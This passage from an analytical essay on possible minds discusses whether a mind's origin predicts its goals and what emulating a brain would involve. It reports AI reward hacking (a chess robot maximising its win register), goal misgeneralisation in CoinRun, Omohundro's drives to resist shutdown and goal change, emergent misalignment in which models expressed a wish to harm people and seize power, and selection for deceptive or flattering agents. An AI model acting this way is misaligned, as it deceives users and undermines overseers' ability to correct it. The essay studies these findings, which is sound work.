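| Two F, then one S | F1, F2, S1, F3, F4, S2, F5, F6, S3 | 6 of 9 |
| Two S, then one F | S1, S2, F1, S3, S4, F2, S5, S6, F3 | 3 of 9 |

Both lists eventually include every mind exactly once. However far the lists are continued, about two thirds of the minds on the first are more intelligent than the person, compared with about one third on the second. Yampolskiy's numerical order does not settle which proportion is right, because a different programming language would give the minds different numbers. Being equally unsure about every mind does not help either. Norton argues that being indifferent between possibilities is not the same as giving them equal probabilities.

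### Weighting by program length

"Most" therefore needs a weighting, a rule that gives each mind a share of the total. One option is to give equal weight to every string of up to n bits. But more than 99.9% of those strings are within nine bits of the maximum length, so the typical string is nearly that long, and raising the maximum changes what is typical.

A common alternative gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about one millionth. The weight is the share of all n-bit strings that begin with the program. A machine that ignores everything after the end of a program treats all these strings as the same program. There are 2^(n−L) of them among the 2^n possible strings, so their share is 2^−L, whatever n is. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning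 of another.

The weighting counts strings separately even if they differ only in bits that have no effect. This amounts to treating minds as if every bit of their programs were set by a coin toss, which is not how engineers or evolution produce them.

The share of minds that are more intelligent than people also depends on the programming language. Suppose that in one language these minds have 60% of the weight and all other minds have 40%. In a second language, the programs for the same more intelligent minds are each three bits longer, and the other programs are unchanged. The first group's weight falls to an eighth, or 7.5% of the original total, so it now has only about 16% of the new total and is no longer the majority.

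Under the broad working sense of "mind", this weighting would probably favour very simple minds, such as learning thermostats, unless some highly intelligent program also turned out to be short. Ziesche and Yampolskiy concluded roughly the opposite. Weighting minds by how likely people are to build them would be a better guide to which ones to expect, but it requires evidence about developers and their methods, which can't be obtained from the number line.

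## Does a mind's origin predict its goals?

Counting possible minds gives no reason to expect one kind rather than another, so predicting what an unfamiliar mind will try to do requires other evidence, and the obvious place to look is its history. A goal here means an outcome that a system keeps steering towards when circumstances change. A thermostat that heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone has a goal in this sense, whether or not it wants anything. If origin predicts goals, someone who knows only that a system evolved or was trained can expect certain things of it; otherwise, those labels only describe its past.

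### Where goals can enter

| Origin | Specified in advance | What does the searching | What survives the search | Where goals can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Rules, often with a formula that scores outcomes | The engineers, then the program within their rules | The text of the program | The formula, including any gap between it and what its authors meant |
| Evolution | Nothing in nature; a score and a format for genomes in the laboratory | Variation and selection | The genomes of whatever reproduced | Dispositions that helped ancestors reproduce |
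| Training | The network's layout, the data or tasks, and the score | An algorithm that adjusts weights | The final weights | The data and the score, and any unintended goal that scores equally well |
| Emulation | The simulator and the recording of a brain | Nothing new, since evolution and one person's life have done the work | That person's memories and dispositions | The person's motives, copying errors and later editing |

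It is easiest to argue that origin predicts goals when a mind evolved naturally. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an intelligent alien would probably have motives related to food, temperature, injury, predators and offspring, because creatures indifferent to all of these leave few descendants. Knowing that the alien evolved suggests its general concerns but not their details. For instance, it would probably be interested in mates, but of its own species. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women. The artists seem to have assumed, mistakenly, that any evolved creature would find a human woman attractive.

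Predictions about an evolved mind's goals come from what selection rewarded rather than from the fact that it evolved. The maze robots that Floreano and Keller described did not need food or mates and did not evolve to seek them. Robots with a simulated battery evolved to return home and recharge, presumably because a robot with a flat battery could no longer add to its score.

An emulation should start with the motives of the person it copies. The economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy of such copies in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, and his emulated workers still want recognisably human things. But he expected employers to copy mainly the few people who were best at their jobs, so the typical emulation would have different motives from the typical person. Bostrom writes that the copying process, or later attempts to make an emulation more intelligent, could corrupt its goals.

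One can look for a designed mind's goal in its program, but what the designers wrote may differ from what they meant. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) describes a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its formula is to maximize the number in that register, its best plan is to increase the number directly instead of playing chess. A programmer who wants the robot to win at chess might write either this formula or one based on games actually won, which would not have this flaw.

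Developers do not write a goal directly into a trained mind. The training algorithm keeps whichever weights score well, and a system with the wrong goal scores as well as one with the right goal if both goals produce the same behaviour on every training task.

### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Their agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels varied, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a series of moves.

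The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right end of the level. They had kept their skill but used it for something that earned no reward. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ, through a new level. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing, and p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path if the system is a device that follows some pattern of behaviour without an aim. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). The probability of a particular goal, given the path, is proportional to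 the goal's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the path if the system has that goal.

Suppose the odds are even that an agent's goal is "get the coin" or "go right". Both goals lead to the same path in training, so the odds are still even after 100,000 levels. The agent then plays a level with the coin on a ledge near the start. Suppose an agent that wanted the coin would miss it one time in ten, and an agent that wanted to go right would miss it nine times in ten. If the agent misses the coin, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of "go right". A second miss on another such level makes them 81 to 1.

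The agents became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level could pursue coins placed anywhere.

Saying that the agent "ignored the coin" needs some care, because it picks up many coins by accident on its way to the right-hand end. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) later reported signs that the agent's internal state does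 not represent the coin. If so, the agent didn't prefer the wall to the coin, because it had no way to take the coin into account.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, showing a preference for colour that nobody had considered. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference must have come from something about the network or the training algorithm.

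All these agents have the same origin in the broad sense. They share a kind of network and a training algorithm, and the CoinRun agents also share a reward. A small difference in the training levels was enough to give them different goals. Someone who knew only that the agents were "trained" could not have said which had which goal, though knowing that the coin had never moved would at least have let them list the possible goals.

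### Is human evolution a guide to machine training?

People are the usual example of minds whose goals differ from what the process that made them selected for. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies, yet, as Langosco and colleagues point out, people tend to care more about food and love than about maximising their number of descendants. These proxies for reproduction are easier to learn because a meal is rewarding within minutes, while its effect on the number of one's grandchildren takes decades to appear. Yudkowsky's example is ice cream, which people enjoy although their distant ancestors never ate it.

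Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a bad analogy for training. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods that had kept its goals acceptable stop working.) A generation of animals takes many billions of learning steps in total, but what they learned is lost when they die, and evolution only slightly changes which traits are common in the next generation. Evolution therefore adjusts the genome, which sets up a brain's learning but does not contain what the brain learns, whereas training adjusts the network itself at every step.

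A summary posted with *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives Pope's related answer to the ice cream example. He argues that evolution could not discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise a behaviour they dislike as soon as they see it. Models are also exposed directly to human values in their training data, while our ancestors never encountered the concept of genetic fitness. Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion and expects training to be less precise than natural selection.

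The CoinRun results partly support both sides. Training adjusted the agents' weights directly, as Pope describes, and they still acquired the wrong goal, so direct access to the network is not enough. But moving some of the coins during training fixed the problem. Natural selection cannot expose organisms to a future environment, such as one with supermarkets, whereas developers can train agents on a situation in advance if they think of it in time.

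*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's conclusion is too strong. It argues that one can fully explain the human case and still use it as one example among others. If every analogy had to share its mechanism with the case at hand, few arguments from past examples would survive. This is fair, but an example with a different mechanism should count for less, and humanity is only a single example.

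It is not clear that humanity is an example of failed alignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's own measure, and that if intelligent species regularly lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of some that had. A participant in the discussion of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* describes human reproduction as far better than chance and far worse than the optimum. Whether that counts as aligned depends on which of the two it is compared with. The dispute matters because arguments about AI can rely heavily on the analogy with evolution. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely on parables and analogies throughout their book on the dangers of AI.

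In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection continues to act on AI systems after developers release them. Selection needs variation, some resemblance between generations, and variants that spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions once companies copy, modify and replace them. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that deceive others and gain power, whatever their makers intended.

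Suppose the company with 5,000 copies of one agent rewrites the instructions for half of them and keeps whichever version has more customers renew their contracts. If flattery makes customers renew, the fleet becomes more flattering, even though nobody asked for this and no weights have changed. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the direction of selection depends on who chooses and what they can see. Dog breeders have selected for friendliness. A company that dropped every version it caught lying would select for honesty or for lies that are harder to catch.

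### Goals that do not depend on origin

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal as one that a mind pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

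Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent mind could still have a goal like counting sand, which many people feel such a mind would recognize as pointless. He uses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. We may well call him irrational, but he could be brilliant at planning around this preference. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that move everyone who grasps them, a mind could be excellent at planning but unable to grasp them. The philosopher Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

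The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not imply that an AI that only wants to count grains of sand is likely, and Bostrom notes that giving an AI a chosen goal might be hard in practice. The thesis therefore rules out predicting a mind's goals from its intelligence alone, but it does not rule out predicting them from its origin. An emulation of a person, for example, would start with that person's goals.

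*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) offers the main alternative to predicting a mind's goals from its origin. Omohundro argues that sufficiently powerful systems will behave alike in certain ways, whatever their goals and whether engineers built them from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His example is a robot whose goal is to win at chess. It can't win games once someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. It also has reason to acquire more computers to play better, and to stop anyone from changing its goal to draughts. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

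Bostrom makes a more careful version of the same argument. Some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because an agent can have good reasons to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as most people do when they file their tax returns. He also describes cases in which an agent would change its own final goals, for instance so that others can trust its promises.

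A claim about all advanced minds is likely to have counterexamples. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, from Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky warns against generalising over every possible mind, because two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He writes that any statement about all minds describable in a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Yampolskiy mentions two obvious candidates for counterexamples, a mind with no final goals and a mind whose goals change at random, neither of which has a steady reason to protect its future.

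Ordinary systems can also fail to meet the argument's conditions. The hand-written chess program in the first section will never resist being switched off, because it can represent only chess positions. The argument applies only if a system has goals that extend into the future, some grasp of how its continued existence affects them, and the means to act on that understanding. These conditions mostly concern capability, so if Omohundro is right, we can learn more about a system's intermediate aims from what it can do than from where it came from.

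Origin could still affect how firmly a mind holds these aims. Most evolved animals avoid death even when surviving serves no further purpose. A chess robot that protects itself only to win games should accept being scrapped if its replacement will win more. This difference would show in their behavior only when they were offered such a replacement.

### Consistent preferences

Part of Omohundro's argument is that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, paying for every trip without getting anywhere better. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove such flaws and behave as if they were maximising a single measure of value, which economists call a utility function.

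*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested language models for this kind of consistency, and *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same method to preferences about education. The language models choose between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers fit a Thurstonian model to the choices. The Thurstonian model gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some variation in the choices. The probability of choosing A over B is then Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If A's mean is one unit above B's and each variance is a half, the language model should choose A about 84% of the time. No set of means can reproduce a strong circular preference, since A's mean would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's, so a good fit means that the choices are largely free of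 such cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' preferences were highly consistent, and more so in larger models. Some of the values were unwelcome, and in some cases a model valued itself above human beings. The increase in consistency with size is roughly what one would expect from Omohundro's argument, although these models had not been redesigning themselves. But a more capable model may simply be better at answering a questionnaire consistently, as a good actor can in character. The study measured choices between described outcomes, which are weaker evidence of goals than an agent's path through a game level. Model size also doesn't predict which preferences a model will have.

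### Preferences passed on through numbers

Language models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, so one trained mind can be part of another's history. In subliminal learning, as researchers call it, a model picks up another model's preference from data that seem unrelated to that preference.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a "teacher" model to love, say, pandas and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that was not a properly formatted list, they trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the results. A control student learned from numbers by a model with no such instructions. Then they asked both students for their favourite animal.

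The effect appeared again, but unevenly. In Qwen, a Chinese model, it was strong for some targets. When the researchers used politicians instead of animals, the control student answered "Donald Trump" about 0.06% of the time, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher favoured him. Some preferences shifted in the opposite direction. For example, students of elephant-loving teachers named elephants less often than the controls did. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrased text instead of numbers and found strong transmission for two of five preferences.

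Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, an addition of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The preference was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question, which makes it look more like a habit attached to a cue than a lasting goal. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time when its instructions opened with the same words as in training, and 12.9% when it had no instructions, compared with 8.9% before training.

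Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about the shortcut. They found the effect in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, even when they trained all its weights. They mainly asked how much teacher and student must have in common, which they could answer because researchers have trained several versions of Pythia that differ in known ways. Some versions share their random starting weights, and others share the order of their training data.

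| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every row, with far more successes than chance alone would have produced. It worked much better between closely related models. In Pythia, the starting weights mattered more than the order of the data, even though they are random numbers that carry no information about the world. In the OLMo models, sharing starting weights helped no more than sharing the training text.

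A preference for pandas is very different from a goal such as winning at chess. It is also unclear how well such traits persist as they pass from model to model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which each model taught the next, and the seven traits tested generally faded or held steady. Still, two students can learn from similar-looking lists of numbers and end up with different preferences because their teachers differed. The label "trained" applies to both students, so predicting the difference would require knowing each one's lineage, the chain of models and data behind it. How alike the models in one lineage are in other respects is a separate question.

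### Narrow training with broad effects

A little extra training on one topic can also change a model's behavior on others. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave hostile answers on unrelated topics after further training on code with security holes. It expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

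Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this effect on a larger scale. They trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds for each, and then had every version complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The large Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. The team confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, showed it with both seeds.

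In one run, DeepSeek had learned about 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment until later. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in 71% of the affected runs, with little loss of the skill. As with the coins, the model's behaviour depended on a detail that no one would mention in describing its origin, in this case how long it was trained.

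The effect does not always require a large model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it in a medium-sized Qwen model by training it on risky financial advice, but they doubt that it is robust. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the effect and even protect the model from later bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the rapid reversal largely disappeared. The subject of the training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which the same Qwen model became misaligned in about 42% of cases after training on bad medical advice and not at all after training on insecure code.

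*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds that their susceptibility to misalignment varies across almost the whole scale it uses. The two newest models were the least susceptible, though newer models were not consistently better. Two others lost more than five percentage points of general capability during the extra training, so some of the apparent malice in such tests may be confusion.

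Training a model on insecure code can make it threaten people. This may happen because the model has already learned something like a villain's persona from countless descriptions of malicious people, and adopting that persona is an easy way to fit the new examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes this view. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for it in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they could partly predict how misaligned a model's answers would be from its internal activity before the narrow training. If this explanation is right, the goals the model expressed came from human writing rather than from the insecure code.

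### Minds made from human writing

Language models have a mixed origin, since training set their weights, but people whose motives come from natural evolution wrote the text they learned from. Bostrom's prediction from inheritance should apply to them in a weaker form, because they learn from millions of people and the fictional characters those people invented, whereas an emulation would copy one person. A language model can write as a saint or a murderer, and further training and instructions determine which it usually resembles.

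To predict human text, a model has to reproduce how people with human values talk, so developers now get an imitation of those values without having to define them. This complicates Bostrom's 2012 expectation that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values and dispositions. His expectation is plausible for an AI that people write by hand. For a model trained on human text, it is harder to establish whether the imitated values guide its actions.

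When a language-model agent objects to being switched off, its behaviour can be hard to interpret. It may be repeating what people and fictional robots say, it may have inferred that it can't finish its task once it is off, or its training may have rewarded staying on. One could try to separate these explanations by changing the situation. An agent that objects only because its task would go unfinished should stop objecting when someone else takes over the task, while an imitator might continue.

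Even a dramatic act can have more than one explanation. If agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's computers, they might have been trying to steal the answers or to find out how the scoring worked. What they looked at there would be some evidence of which explanation was right.

Yampolskiy left open the question of whether a mind's origin can be inferred from its behaviour. It can never be inferred with certainty, because an engineer could copy the evolved maze robot's weights into a new program by hand, and the copy would drive exactly like the original. Behaviour can still make some origins more probable than others. A system that writes fluent English has almost certainly learned from human text, directly or through another model, because nobody knows how to write such a program by hand.

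Smaller facts about a system's history are harder to recover. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's number lists from the control's. Given one list from each, it would identify the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that one cannot meaningfully separate the two sets. That is true of single lists, but if the extra three percentage points are not noise, they would add up over the 10,000 lists in a training set, and someone with both sets could probably tell which was which.

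## What difference does it make what a mind runs on?

In philosophy, multiple realisability is the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state or carry out the same function. For example, people, pocket calculators and abacuses can all do addition. Substrate independence is the related claim that the same kinds of mental state can occur in different materials. Yampolskiy's test for copied minds, discussed below, relies on this claim.

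Neither idea implies that any material will do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth therefore prefers the term "substrate flexibility", meaning that mental states could occur in some materials other than living tissue, but perhaps not in all.

### What survives a change of machine

When a program moves from one digital computer to another, it keeps the same input-output function, the rule that links each possible input to an output. In practice, different chips may round long sums differently, which occasionally makes a language model choose a different word. A chess program will choose the same move on a phone as on a laptop if it searches equally far ahead on both. But under a tournament clock, it may have to stop searching sooner on the phone, and then it will play worse. Other properties depend even more on the hardware.

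| Property | Living neurons | Digital chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | From one or two spikes a second to over 200 in fruit flies | A few billion cycles a second |
| Energy | About 20 watts for a whole human brain | Over 1,000 watts for one large AI chip |
| Copying | No known way to duplicate what a brain has learned | Exact copies of the stored files |
| Pausing | Cells need constant supplies and keep changing | Operators can save the state and resume later |
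| Noise | The same stimulus can produce different activity | Error correction keeps the stored digits fixed |
| Lifespan | Ends when the cells die | Can outlast any particular chip |

If engineers ran an emulation of a person 1,000 times faster than the original brain, it would live through a subjective year in about 8.8 hours and 80 years in about 29 days. If a colleague took five seconds to answer a question, the emulation would wait what felt like 83 minutes. It could finish a long mathematical proof in a morning, but it could not speed up physical processes such as the growth of wheat.

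If we compare only their answers, the emulation and a slower version with the same experiences count as the same mind, even though the emulation can do far more in the same amount of time.

A speed-up of 1,000 times is harder to achieve than it looks from the figures in the table, because a chip needs many cycles to simulate one event in one neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum standard for emulation that includes tracking events at a resolution of microseconds or finer. At 1,000 times normal speed, the computer would have one nanosecond to simulate each microsecond. In that time, a typical chip completes about three cycles and light travels 30 centimetres. Distant parts of a brain take milliseconds to affect one another, so the machines simulating them could exchange data less often, but neighbouring neurons would allow much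 less delay. The example therefore assumes much better machines as well as a finished emulation.

### Computation that dies with its hardware

Digital programs are easy to copy because engineers make every chip of a given type carry out the same instructions in the same way. Keeping 1s and 0s distinct takes energy, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2022 that some future machines might do without this reliability. A network could learn on analogue hardware whose components all differ slightly. Its weights would come to suit those particular components and might be useless on another machine.

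Hinton called this mortal computation because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). Ordinary software is immortal in his sense, since its weights or instructions can outlast any particular machine. Engineers could still train a second mortal machine to imitate the first, but it would not be an exact copy.

Silicon chips can be mortal in this way too. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to find circuits for a reconfigurable chip. According to Seth, some of the circuits depended on exactly where their components were relative to the chip's power supply, and others depended on room temperature. Thompson tried to overcome the temperature dependence by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

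The cultures of neurons that played Pong are a clearer case. Each array had about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*. Kagan and colleagues report apparent learning within five minutes of play in their DishBrain system. Whatever a culture learned was in its own cells and connections, which nobody knows how to copy into another dish. The experimenters could reuse the game, the electrode layout and the feedback rules, but each new culture had to learn for itself.

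The CL1, a commercial device from Cortical Labs, connects living neurons to ordinary computing equipment. When its cells die, the owner needs a new culture. In the Doom experiment, the researcher could keep an exact copy of the learning algorithm but not of the cells.

The main Pong comparison was between earlier and later play in the same session, so it is better evidence of short-term adaptation than of lasting memory. Lasting memory would require a culture to start its next session with an advantage.

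Copying and lifespan depend on whether a machine keeps its program separate from its hardware. Thompson's circuits ran on silicon, as the chess program did, but like the neuron cultures they did not keep the two separate. "Digital" is therefore a more useful label than "silicon" for predicting whether a mind can be copied.

### Does a mind need living matter?

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. By "conscious" he means having experiences. The main rival view, computational functionalism, holds that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that Seth treats the two views as answers to different questions, the first about what is necessary for consciousness and the second about what is sufficient. He thinks that if computation is not sufficient,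 conscious digital AI is very likely impossible, even if life is not necessary.

In the best-known argument for substrate flexibility, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. It would be strange if their experience faded while they went on describing it as vividly as ever, so perhaps the silicon brain is conscious too.

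The philosopher Ned Block objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on living tissue, it will change as silicon parts replace the tissue, and the person need not notice. Rosa Cao, also a philosopher, doubts that such parts could exist. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical signals, passes freely through cell membranes, so the replacements would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places. Other research suggests that neurons fire some spikes to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties their signalling to their metabolism.

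Cao's objection is a serious problem for replacing neurons one by one, but software that simulated the whole brain could include simulated nitric oxide. Seth replies that simulating a thing does not always produce it. A computer simulating rain does not make anything wet, although one simulating a chess player does play chess. Seth accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation may count as intelligent, because intelligence is about what a system does. His argument therefore gives little reason to exclude digital systems from the working sense of "mind", which makes no claim about experience.

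*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) divides biological naturalism into two types. On the first, biology matters even if other materials could process information in all the same ways. Block's "meat hypothesis" allows for something like this, since it says consciousness may depend on the biological mechanisms beneath the computation. An AND gate, which switches on only when both its inputs are on, can be made from electrical circuits or water pipes, and this type of view treats such differences in material as important.

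Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support such a view. If a chip took over part of a patient's brain and processed information in the same way, the patient would pass every test of consciousness as before. They accept that the view could still be true. The patient's reports would not establish computational functionalism either, because the patient would give the same reports whether or not any experience remained.

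The second type of view holds that living systems can process information in ways that other systems can't. This claim is testable, but its supporters have to show both that an ability is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig see little evidence for this so far. One proposed difference is that brains are partly analogue, so a digital computer can't exactly follow a chaotic process in a brain. A digital computer can't exactly follow the atmosphere either, yet weather models reproduce the size, speed and formation of hurricanes.

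In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that life is difficult to use as a dividing line because many of the properties Seth discusses may be unique to living things only for now. Some machines already use continuous-time processes, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industry in mind. A biological naturalist may have to call such machines alive or keep changing the criterion to properties that machines still lack.

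Commentators on Seth's article disagree about how consciousness depends on what a mind is made of. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth relies too heavily on predictive processing, a theory that explains perception as the brain's attempt to reduce errors in its predictions. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, among other things, and argues that anyone is very unlikely to set convincing limits on which substrates could be conscious. Without agreement on which property of a substrate matters, one can't reliably sort minds by substrate.

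### How close is brain emulation?

For Zanichelli and colleagues, a simulation need only produce the same outputs as the original system, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original brain's neurons.

To build an emulation, researchers would record a living brain's activity, then preserve the brain, slice it and photograph the slices to map its connections. They would use the recordings and this map, called a connectome, to build a model and test whether it behaves like the original.

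The fruit fly is among the most advanced cases. An adult's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons. By September 2025, researchers had complete, proofread connectomes of a female brain and of a male's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons. Whole-brain models based on these maps have successfully predicted how neurons respond and what some circuits do in feeding and grooming. The simplest kind of model neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. Researchers can activate some of the model's neurons, see which others fire, and check the prediction in living flies.

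These models do not meet the minimum standard for an emulation. Connectomes made with electron microscopes show little about the chemicals and receptors that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the activity of whole circuits. No one has recorded every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so there is no complete record to check a model against.

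It is also unclear whether such a model copies a particular fly or flies in general. Even genetically identical flies have stable individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left. To count as an emulation of one fly, a model should turn the way that fly did. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, a simpler animal, up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two individuals of the same age and sex.

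Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammalian brain. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In a similar volume of human brain, researchers identified roughly 16,000 cells but fully proofread only 104 neurons. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

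Running a human emulation would also take a lot of memory and power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more than that, which is optimistic, the whole brain would need at least 1.3 million gigabytes, the memory of about 4,500 of the largest AI chips available in 2025. At over 1,000 watts each, those chips would use more than 200,000 times as much power as a human brain.

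### Testing whether a copy is the same mind

Anyone who produced an emulation would need a way to check it against the original. Yampolskiy proposes a variant of the Turing test in which the original mind questions its copy through text alone, so that an unusual substrate does not prejudice the examiner. The original should ask about things only it would know, such as passwords, personal preferences and recent dreams. In another version, a third party questions both minds to see whether they always give the same answer. He warns against relying too heavily on questions about the substrate, since a person and a robot may reasonably give different answers when asked if they are hungry.

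The test is good at exposing a copy with missing memories. Someone guessing the answers to 20 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions has about one chance in a million of getting them all right. But a correct password shows only that the copy has the password, which a thief might also have.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a more convincing impostor, a language model trained on someone's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions without copying anything about how the writer's brain works. If asked about a childhood event that the diary does not mention, it would probably invent a memory, while a true emulation would remember the event or report that it could not. The best questions are therefore about things the original remembers but has never written down. But the examiner can ask only a limited number of questions, and a copy that answers them all correctly could still differ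 from the original in other ways.

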